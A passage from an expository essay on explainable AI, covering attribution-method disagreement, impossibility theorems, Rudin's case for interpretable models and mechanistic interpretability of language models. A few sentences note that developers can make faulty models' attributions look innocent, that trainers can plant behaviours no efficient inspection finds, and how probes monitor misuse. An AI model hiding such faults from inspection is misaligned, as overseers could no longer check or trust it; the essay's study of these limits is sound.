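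An explanation can also leave out the most important fact. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant about her debts and never mention that a different postcode would also have got her the loan.

### Why the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of them, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often run into conflicting answers. One recalled two explanations of a refused loan, one in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another in which it counted against it.

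The researchers then compared six attribution methods on models for criminal records, German loan applications, news articles and photographs. For the news articles, they looked at the eleven words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same rank in both lists. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well when both scored whole patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad both score single pixels, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. The correlation between these two methods was only 0.001.

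Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to the score for every £1,000 of income, and the applicant earns the average income of £30,000. The gradient for income is 0.01, the effect of earning another £1,000. Some methods multiply the gradient by her income, which gives 0.30. Her SHAP value is zero because she earns the same as the average applicant. All three numbers are correct, but they would place income differently in a ranking.

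Krishna and colleagues' results on the criminal records fit this. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which also measures a slope. Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with the method that multiplies gradient by input, since both account for the input's distance from a reference point. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

But people who call all of these numbers "importance" will still be misled. In a later survey, Krishna and colleagues asked 14 people who had faced such conflicts at work how they resolved them. Seven relied on a rule of thumb, such as preferring the method that was newer or easier to use. Five had no answer. Only two suggested measuring which explanation fitted the model better. The paper claims that 86 per cent of responses showed arbitrary choices or none at all, but with only 14 people the exact figure means little.

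*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This could spare data scientists some confusion. But it changes the model to suit the methods, and two methods can agree without answering the question the user asked.

### What attributions cannot predict

People often want to know how a model's output would change if one input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing at answering this question.

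An applicant cannot tell from the attribution for her income whether a raise would help her, even in a model where income is the only input. Attributions must add up to the gap between her output and the average, so income gets the whole gap. If her output is 0.40 and the average is 0.50, the attribution is −0.10. Two such models could both give her 0.40 and average 0.50 over the reference group, so the attribution would be −0.10 in both. Yet with £2,000 more income, she could score 0.45 in one and 0.35 in the other.

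The theorem extends this to any number of inputs and to every method with two properties. The method must be *complete*, meaning that its attributions add up to the gap. It must also be *linear*, which here means that if a model just adds up separate effects, each input gets what it would get if its effect were the whole model. Take any two ways a model might behave near the applicant, such as rising or falling with income. There are models that behave in each way and receive the same attribution. For any rule that tries to tell the two apart from the attribution, it follows that

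specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how reliably the rule correctly identifies a behaviour as present, and specificity is how reliably it correctly identifies the behaviour as absent. Each is measured on the model where it is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and no rule can do better on one without doing worse on the other.

The theorem applies only when the reference group includes people who differ enough from the applicant and the family of possible models is flexible enough to behave one way near her and another way elsewhere. Neural networks are that flexible, but linear models are not, and attributions do give the right answer for linear models. The proof also concerns the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable for the networks people train than for the ones in the proof.

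Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks for each dataset, took 20 examples, and moved one input at a time up and down by a tenth of its range to measure how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the change little better than chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, presumably because they depend only on the model's behaviour near the example. No method did well on images.

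The worst case matters in practice because people do use Shapley values this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took values near zero to mean that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on survival. The values still correctly divide up the gap between a person and a group, but the theorem shows that they don't support this kind of conclusion.

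*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions if some of the inputs are correlated. It suggests attributing the output to groups of inputs instead, much as the Wells Fargo method combines several measures of credit history into one factor.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model many times instead. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model reacts to a watermark covering ten pixels, catching over 90 per cent of real effects with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels. The applicant's question about a raise, though, would take only a few runs of the bank's network to answer.

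### Which test of faithfulness?

When methods disagree, which explanation is most faithful can depend on how faithfulness is measured. Researchers use different measures, and Shanklin and colleagues show that these can contradict each other. They compare eight measures and work through an example with three.

A model has four inputs and gives a score of 20. Removing one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each name a different pair of inputs as the most important:

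| Top two inputs | Error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | Points lost if only these two remain (lower is better) | Points lost if these two go (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each measure. The one that lists inputs 1 and 2 perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single input, but those two inputs alone score only one point because they have little effect without the others.

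Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, found a similar conflict in practice. They compared eight versions of Shapley values on data about credit, fraud and other risks, computing them all the same way so that only the definitions differed. No version was best on every measure. Those that attributed most of a decision to a few inputs did well when the researchers restored inputs in order of importance, but they changed more when the data changed slightly. The more stable versions did better when the researchers removed inputs.

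Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation that names two inputs could mean either that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Testers have to decide what an explanation is supposed to mean before they can check whether it is true.

They apply this to American loan notices. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2 points, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and recent applications. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the bank had the wrong figure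 for an applicant's use of credit, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by how much correcting each one would help can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two facts is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which rule lenders should use. Since a notice is partly meant to help people find errors, a bank could reasonably run both calculations and examine the cases where they differ.

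### Finding faults

Defenders of these methods can reply that even a partly wrong explanation can expose a mistake. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of unseen messages correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the messages' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

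The researchers also trained a version without many of these misleading words. It did worse on the usual test, which used the original kind of message, getting 88.6 per cent right. But on web pages about the same two subjects it got 69.0 per cent right, compared with 57.3 for the first classifier, so choosing by the usual test would have meant choosing the wrong model. In another experiment, people with no training in machine learning looked at LIME's explanations and marked words for deletion. After three rounds, which took them about eleven minutes in all, the classifier was much better on the web pages.

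Another example in the same paper is weaker evidence. The researchers trained a model on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. LIME highlighted the snow, and most of the students who saw the explanations worked out what was wrong. But the researchers had planted this fault and made it very simple.

The case of the religious messages is convincing because fresh data, the web pages, confirmed what LIME had led the researchers to suspect. A false alarm would have wasted a little of the researchers' time. An explanation that looks sensible is much weaker evidence that a model is sound, since a fault may affect other cases or take a form that the method cannot express, like the sepia tint. A developer who wants to hide a fault can also build a model whose attributions look innocent.

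## Can a capable model be fully explained, or should a readable one replace it?

LIME, SHAP and other post-hoc methods describe the bank's network without replacing it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that banks, hospitals and courts should use interpretable models instead of black-box models for serious decisions.

### Rudin's argument

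Rudin treats an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, the bank could use the simple model instead of the network. But an imitation that agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time, for example, is wrong for one applicant in ten, and Rudin concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the network.

That conclusion is too quick, because anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree about a particular applicant and discard the explanation if they don't. Rudin also argues that two models can agree on an output for different reasons, and this is harder to answer. The example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that its model depended on race, and accused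 COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't.

The argument also assumes that an explanation has to replace the whole model. A statement such as "You would have got the loan with debts at 38 per cent of income" can be exactly true of the bank's network without replacing it. Rudin thinks such statements are not enough, because people often have to combine a model's output with information the model doesn't use. COMPAS, for instance, does not take into account how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to allow for that separately, but many may not know that it is left out. If the model were readable, they could see the omission.

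### How well do readable models predict?

Rudin's best-known example is a model from CORELS, a program that searches for short lists of rules. Using records from Broward County in Florida, it produced this list, which predicts a new arrest within two years if any of three rules applies:

1. The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
2. The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
3. The person has more than three prior offences.

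*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared rule lists from CORELS with COMPAS on ten test sets. The rule lists averaged 66.5 per cent accuracy and COMPAS 66.0 per cent. Accuracy varied by almost two points from one test set to another, so the half-point difference does not show that either is more accurate.

The three rules need only age, sex and criminal record, whereas COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake. But readable rules can still be unfair. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted a new arrest much more often for black people than for white people.

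This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning. Rudin says that its documentation suggests people could read the model if the company published it. The tie therefore shows only that a secret model had no advantage over three public rules. A complicated learned model might have done better, although Rudin cites other studies in which standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as readable models.

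A contest that FICO ran in 2018 is closer to the bank's problem. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted whether borrowers would default, and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on the data. Her team won a prize with an additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each factor, much like a scorecard.

Readability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin and colleagues found that the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on the same data. They gained more by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and then trying again. A test on a fixed dataset does not measure this benefit. Rudin therefore objects to a chart in DARPA's 2016 call for proposals that showed accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain.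 The chart had no units and was not based on data.

### Many good models

A few rules may do as well as a complicated model because many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman observed this and called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's.

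Suppose the bank tests its models on 1,000 past loans and the best one misjudges a third of them. Chance alone would typically shift that error rate by about 1.5 percentage points, so the test cannot distinguish between models whose error rates are within a point of each other, and there may be a huge number of such models.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that a large enough Rashomon set, the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one, is likely to include a simple model. Every possible model can be pictured as a point in space, with models that make similar predictions close together. Simple models are scattered through this space so that no complicated model is very far from one. If the good models fill a large enough ball, at least one simple model must lie inside it.

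Noise tends to enlarge the set of models that are about equally accurate. Whether someone repays a loan, for example, depends partly on later illness or unemployment, which no model can learn from the application form. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "in many domains". But *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) cautions that the Rashomon effect may be weaker where there is little noise. Recognising a sparrow in a photograph is such a case, because the photograph usually contains everything needed. The argument against a trade-off is therefore strong for loans and reoffending, but much weaker for the tasks that made neural networks famous.

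The Rashomon effect also causes a problem for explanations. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that equally accurate models can give contradictory reasons for the same output. Even a perfectly faithful explanation then describes only the model that training happened to produce. Readable models have this problem too. One good scorecard might refuse the applicant while another accepts her, but the bank can read both, choose one and defend its choice.

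### Images, cost and length

Rules about age or debt make sense because each input already means something, but a single pixel or letter does not, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. For images, Rudin's answer is the prototype network. During training, it picks out parts of training photographs as typical examples, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and scores each species by a weighted sum of the similarities, so the similarities determine the result. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from.

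They are only partly readable, though. A person can see that the network matched one throat to another, but not whether it was responding to colour, texture or lighting, because an ordinary deep network calculates the similarity.

Cost is another objection. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ · number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a new rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS finds the best list for the Florida data in under a minute because its designers proved theorems that rule out most candidates in advance. Other kinds of readable model need their own shortcuts, and someone who knows the subject has to decide what "readable" should mean. Rudin accepts this extra work because a flawed model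 does more harm when the stakes are high. That argument is persuasive for a parole system, but a company that charges for each prediction from a secret model has little reason to agree.

Some rule lists are also too long to follow. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can keep seven things in mind at once, give or take two, and complains that older algorithms may use 200 conditions where five would do. If a task really needs 200, individual decisions are easier to explain with a balanced decision tree than with a list. The last rule in a list applies only when all the earlier ones have failed, so explaining it means going through the whole list. A balanced tree with 200 endpoints reaches any one of them in about eight questions. The applicant could easily follow her own path, but a regulator would still struggle to understand the whole tree.

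### Building concepts into a language model

The most ambitious attempt so far at a readable language model is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. Earlier readable designs, such as networks that build each prediction from examples in their training data, were much smaller.

In an ordinary language model, the last layer produces a long list of numbers, h, and the model scores each possible word by multiplying h by that word's weights. Madsen and colleagues inserted a module that first splits h into three parts. One is a sum of named concepts, such as "state elections". Another is a sum of unnamed concepts, which the model finds for itself during training. The third is whatever remains. The scoring step only multiplies and adds, so each word's score splits up exactly:

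score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Suppose "ballot" scores 9, of which "state elections" contributes 5. If a user removes that contribution, the score falls to 4. The 5 is exact, whereas a LIME coefficient is an estimate.

To get the names, the team built a program that sorted hundreds of millions of descriptive tags into more than 33,000 concepts and then labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training rewarded the model for recognising the labelled concepts and for leaving little in the remainder.

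In the final version, 89 per cent of the output came through concepts, measured by the size of their contributions. That figure includes unnamed concepts, and the model can use up to 128 of these per token but only 32 named ones. The names are also imperfect, with an average score of 3.8 out of 5 from an AI judge that compared each label with the words the concept promotes most. Madsen and colleagues warn that a concept labelled "sports" could carry hidden information about gender, which would make the label misleading even though the concept's contribution would still be exact.

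Before it was trained to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven tests, compared with 48.2 to 67.3 per cent for six other open models of similar size. Afterwards it averaged 33.6 per cent on six tests, while five comparable models averaged about 45 per cent. The other models used two to sixteen times as much computing power, so these scores cannot show how much of the gap is due to readability. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of computing power, and found that the loss in performance from the module did not grow with scale. This is better evidence about the effect of readability, though Steerling-8B is about 350 times smaller than Kimi K3.

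The module shows which concepts raised a word's score, but not why those concepts were active. An ordinary network activates them, and Madsen and colleagues "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

### Suzuki and Wang's theorem

Suzuki and Wang (2026) proved in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that when a model does a complex task well, no explanation of it can be both understandable to people and completely faithful to the model. They use an explanation's length as a stand-in for how understandable it is, since nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read.

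The theorem relies on two measures. *Perplexity* is one divided by the probability that the model assigned to the right output. If the probability was 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and its base-2 logarithm is 3 bits. A better model has a lower perplexity. *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that prints the output when given the input. "01" repeated a million times has a very low complexity because one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that would allow a much shorter program.

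A *completely faithful* explanation, in this theorem, is a text from which a fixed program can calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone likes. With all lengths in bits, and averaging over the task, Suzuki and Wang showed that

log perplexity + length of explanation ≥ Kolmogorov complexity − small terms

The small terms are a constant and twice the logarithm of the explanation's length.

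The proof turns the explanation into a program. Anyone with the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and so use a standard code that gives likely outputs short codewords. An output with probability 1/8 needs about 3 bits, the same as its log perplexity. The explanation and the codeword together are enough to print the output, so their combined length cannot be much less than that of the shortest program that prints it.

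Suppose the right output has a complexity of 10,000 bits. If a good model has a log perplexity of 2,000 bits, a completely faithful explanation of it needs roughly 8,000 bits, or about 1,140 characters of plain English text. A poor model with a log perplexity of 9,000 bits might need an explanation of only 1,000 bits. If the output is 10,000 coin tosses, even the best possible model has a log perplexity of 10,000 bits, and "heads and tails are equally likely" explains that model completely. The theorem therefore requires a long explanation only when a model accurately predicts an output that has no short description.

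### How strong is the limit?

The theorem sets only a very low minimum length for explanations of short outputs. An output's complexity can never be much greater than its length, because a program can contain the output and print it. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation of a 500-word answer to be much longer than 500 words. The bank's yes or no is a single bit, too little to matter next to the theorem's small terms.

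A short explanation that meets the definition may also be useless. "The network gives her a 0.40 chance of repaying" is completely faithful for the applicant's case because it gives the probability of each outcome, but it does not explain why she got that score. Suzuki and Wang note that people who also want the model's internal states explained can count them as part of the output, which makes the output much longer.

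The result also extends to explanations of a whole model, which must be at least about as long as the explanation for any single input. This requirement is weak if every answer is short, but the same theorem gives a much stronger one if we treat a long list of questions as one input and all the answers as one output. Suppose a model has memorised a directory of a million random seven-digit phone numbers. Each number has a complexity of about 23 bits, so the minimum length for explaining a single answer is small. The million numbers together require about 23 million bits, so a complete explanation of the model has to contain the directory in some form.

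A large language model is probably in a similar position, since it has presumably memorised millions of unrelated facts. Its weights are a completely faithful explanation of it, but like Kimi K3's, they are far too numerous for anyone to read. The theorem does not rule out a much shorter explanation, because nobody can calculate the complexity of a task like conversation. Suzuki and Wang hypothesise that none exists, on the grounds that programs wrote poor text until models became very large.

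Even when a short, faithful explanation exists, it may be impractical to find. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs that finding one is typically NP-hard for non-trivial models, so no known method is fast in every case. CORELS shows that people can sometimes solve such problems anyway.

The theorem's most important limit is that it covers only complete explanations. An explanation does not count as complete if it gets one probability slightly wrong for one input. Suzuki and Wang prove nothing about explanations that are 99 per cent faithful, and leave those to future work. They conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete.

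### Choosing what to explain

Scientists have long worked with incomplete explanations. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules do not attract one another, but engineers use it because they know roughly when the error matters. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) replies to Rudin that science has never demanded strict fidelity to the truth, and that the real task is to separate useful simplification from deception. Oh defends post-hoc methods in scientific research on similar grounds, provided that researchers state the limits of an explanation and test it against evidence. Oh does not extend this defence to models that generate text or images.

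This is a good answer to the charge that every explanation "must be wrong", but many explanations don't meet the standard it sets. Engineers know at which pressures the gas law becomes inaccurate, whereas a bank that sends out the top two SHAP values usually doesn't know when those values misrepresent its network.

It also gives the bank no reason to prefer the network. Rudin suggests prohibiting black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems hard to object to. If the bank's scorecard is as accurate as its network, the bank should use the scorecard. If the network is more accurate, a regulator can see by how much and decide whether the gain is worth it.

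Where no readable model is good enough, people have to choose what they need explained. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to respond to the word "portable", which appeared on the image to identify the type of machine. Rudin grants that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. A hospital can also test for it directly by covering the word, running the network again and checking whether the diagnosis changes, without understanding anything else about the network.

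## How far can researchers read the internals of a large model?

The hospital could cover the word "portable" because somebody already suspected it, but nobody can list in advance every fault a large language model might have. Some researchers therefore study a model's internal parts to work out how it produces its outputs, a field called *mechanistic interpretability*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an early success from 2014, when two researchers found that the early layers of a network that recognised photographs detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Researchers have found language models harder to interpret.

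### Concepts as directions

A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a list of thousands of numbers for each one. Every layer adds something to these lists. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for each possible next token. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's. The MLP layers between them consist of neurons that work on one token's list at a time. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the list by its weights, much like a unit in the bank's network, and produces one number, its *activation*. It then multiplies its own fixed set of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the list. The weights are the same for every input but the activations change with every token, so researchers record the activations to see what the model does with a particular text.

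Just as two numbers define an arrow on a sheet of paper, several thousand numbers define an arrow in a space of several thousand dimensions. Researchers usually hypothesize that each concept has its own direction in that space. The further a token's arrow extends in the "Texas" direction, the more strongly Texas figures in the computation at that point. If two concepts are present, their arrows add up.

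Some concepts need more than one line to represent them. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes loops for the days of the week and a smooth curve for the years of history in *the world inside neural networks*. Researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2024 that such shapes would change little for their work, because it relies mainly on being able to add and scale concepts. They wrote that it would be "back to the drawing board" if concepts could not be added and scaled.

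A concept's direction need not line up with any one neuron. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. Suppose the five directions are spread evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, with "apple" between "dog" and "heart". To measure how strongly a concept is present, the network multiplies the arrow by that concept's direction, number by number, and adds up the results. If the network ignores any reading below 0.4, it gets these results:

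| Concepts present | "Dog" reading | "Apple" reading | "Heart" reading | What the network detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | Dog |
| Dog and heart | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | Apple |

The scheme works as long as dogs and hearts rarely occur together. With thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller, so a network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons, with few mistakes.

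Superposition would also explain why many neurons look *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the individual neuron was "not a natural unit for human understanding" and looked for a better one.

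### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to rewrite a model's activations as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its directions are called *features*. To build one, researchers:

1. run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations x at one layer;
2. compute a strength for every feature, f = max(0, W₁x + b₁), where there are many more features than numbers in x;
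3. rebuild the activations from those strengths, x̂ = W₂f + b₂, where each column of W₂ is one feature's direction;
4. adjust both sets of weights to minimise the loss.

In the standard version, the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features explain any given token. Researchers also have to limit the length of the directions, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

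Researchers have to choose λ, so the dictionary depends partly on how much they value simplicity. Suppose one way of rebuilding x has an error of 2 and strengths that add up to 10, and another has an error of 5 and strengths that add up to 3. With λ at 0.2, the losses are 4 and 5.6, so the more accurate version has the lower loss. With λ at 1, the losses are 12 and 8, so the simpler version does.

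To name a feature, people or another AI model read the passages that activate it most strongly. Anthropic's first attempt in 2023 split 512 neurons of a very small model into more than 4,000 features, including one for "God". In 2024 the company extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English text, Japanese text and photographs.

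Autoencoders lose a lot of information when they rebuild a model's activations. Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. OpenAI built an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. When GPT-4 ran on the rebuilt activations, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The missing information therefore included much of what made GPT-4 better than weaker models.

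The features the autoencoder does capture may also be misleading. Barez and colleagues list several faults, including features that never activate, duplicates, and dictionaries that change when training starts from different random numbers. In *absorption*, a feature for words beginning with S may fail to activate on "short" because a separate "short" feature responds to that word instead. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that different teams produced different maps of the same model. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

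Researchers have run a sanity check on sparse autoencoders like the one for saliency maps. They trained the autoencoders on networks with random weights, and the resulting features often received summary scores similar to those of features from trained networks. A clear label for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the concept, and no evidence that the model uses it.

### Altering a part and watching the output

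Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature. They run the model up to a chosen layer, where they weaken, strengthen or replace the feature, and then let the remaining layers finish the calculation. When Anthropic's researchers set Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Such a result is hard to explain if the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. But an activation ten times above its normal range puts the model in a state that no real text produces, so smaller changes are a better guide to how it usually works. Disabling part of a model can also mislead researchers when the output stays the same. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers which sport Michael Jordan plays, it uses one pathway that depends on Jordan and another that promotes sports in general, and both make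 "basketball" more likely. Someone who disabled only one pathway might see the same answer and wrongly conclude that the pathway did nothing.

### From Dallas to Austin

The Jordan example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed attempt up to then to follow a commercial model's computations from input to output. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small model at the time, to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It may have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or simply memorised a similar sentence.

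The researchers first built a *replacement model*. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to imitate what all the MLP layers do. For each prompt they added "error nodes", which supply whatever the imitation gets wrong, and copied the original model's attention patterns unchanged. With these held fixed, the input to any feature t is a simple sum over the earlier features s:

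input to t = Σ (activation of s × strength of the link from s to t) + error terms

For example, if the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its link to the "say Austin" feature has a strength of 0.5, "Texas" contributes 2 to "say Austin". In an *attribution graph*, points represent features and arrows represent these contributions. A program removes the weakest contributions, and a person groups the remaining features by meaning.

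In the graph for this prompt, "Dallas" activated "Texas", while "capital" activated "say a capital". Both routes led to "say Austin". To check that the original model worked this way too, Lindsey and colleagues altered the groups of features in Haiku itself:

| Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, but "Texas" hardly changes |
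| Suppress "say a capital" | The model's answer is no longer a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last row is the most convincing. The researchers took the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and nothing in the prompt about Dallas mentioned California. If the model had only memorised the sentence, swapping in those features would not have made it answer Sacramento. The graph also contained a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both the shortcut and the intermediate step of identifying the state.

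In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues repeated the city-to-capital task without a replacement model. They found small sets of ordinary neurons that linked a city to its state, and could change the output by altering them. The intermediate step is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of Anthropic's features.

Tracing can reveal things that the output alone would not. When Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They had expected it to improvise and choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. But they found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model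 had not planned ahead in the other poems or their features had missed the planning.

### What the traces leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model did. The error nodes have no interpretation. The graphs also don't explain why attention moved information from one word to another, because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model.

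Some of the checks are also less independent of the graph than they look. The researchers held the layers before a certain point at the altered values, which guarantees that some direct effects there match the graph. They therefore relied mostly on changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento". This is the right test, but it can confirm a graph's main steps without confirming every arrow.

Tracing how a model produced an answer is slow. A trained person can often spot the key mechanism in ten minutes but usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture, not counting follow-up experiments. At one hour per prompt, a million prompts would take 500 people about a year. Researchers can trace a worrying answer after the fact, but not everything a widely used model writes.

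A second problem is that several explanations may fit the same behaviour. Take a network that outputs yes when exactly one of two statements, A and B, is true. It might compute "A or B, but not both", or it might compute "A without B, or B without A". Both give the same answers for all four possible inputs. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched very small networks exhaustively and found many separate circuits, meaning sets of connected parts, that each reproduced the whole behaviour. They also found that a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. Experiments that altered internal parts did not always narrow the candidates to one explanation. Nobody can search a large model this thoroughly, so a researcher who finds one circuit that works doesn't know how many others would also work.

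These gaps matter most for safety. Lindsey and colleagues write that their methods might catch a dangerous mechanism by luck but would very likely miss one. If one model in ten had such a mechanism, and tracing revealed it a quarter of the time, finding nothing would lower the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10 per cent to 7.7 per cent. If tracing worked 95 per cent of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.6 per cent. Better tools would therefore make finding nothing stronger evidence of safety, but cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a trainer can plant some behaviours that no efficient inspection will find.

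### A simpler tool that worked better

Researchers who already know what they are looking for can use a *linear probe*. Astral Codex Ten explains the simplest kind with a three-neuron model. If the neurons' average activations are (0.8, 0, 0.35) when the text is about cats, that list is the "cat" direction. A new text with activations (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.70, while one with (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) scores only about 0.12. More often, researchers use logistic regression to fit the direction to labelled examples. FICO uses the same method for credit scores, with debts and late payments in place of activations.

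In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared how well probes and sparse autoencoders recognise harmful requests. A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request missing from its training examples. No single autoencoder feature could recognise harmful requests reliably, even in the training examples. A combination of features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on new kinds of request. Training the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

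This was a fair practical test, because if the features are the model's real concepts, and harmfulness is one of them, a handful of features should detect it well. But a probe detects only the property its labels define, and it doesn't show how the model arrived at the activation. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools can test an existing hypothesis, but argue that thinking of the right one will often be the hardest part. For example, a researcher would have had to suspect that the model plans its rhymes before thinking to train a probe for "rabbit" at a line break.

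Probes also take little compute, because the model computes the activations anyway and the probe adds one multiplication for each number in them. By early 2026 Google DeepMind was running them on its public Gemini models to detect misuse.

### Are neurons readable after all?

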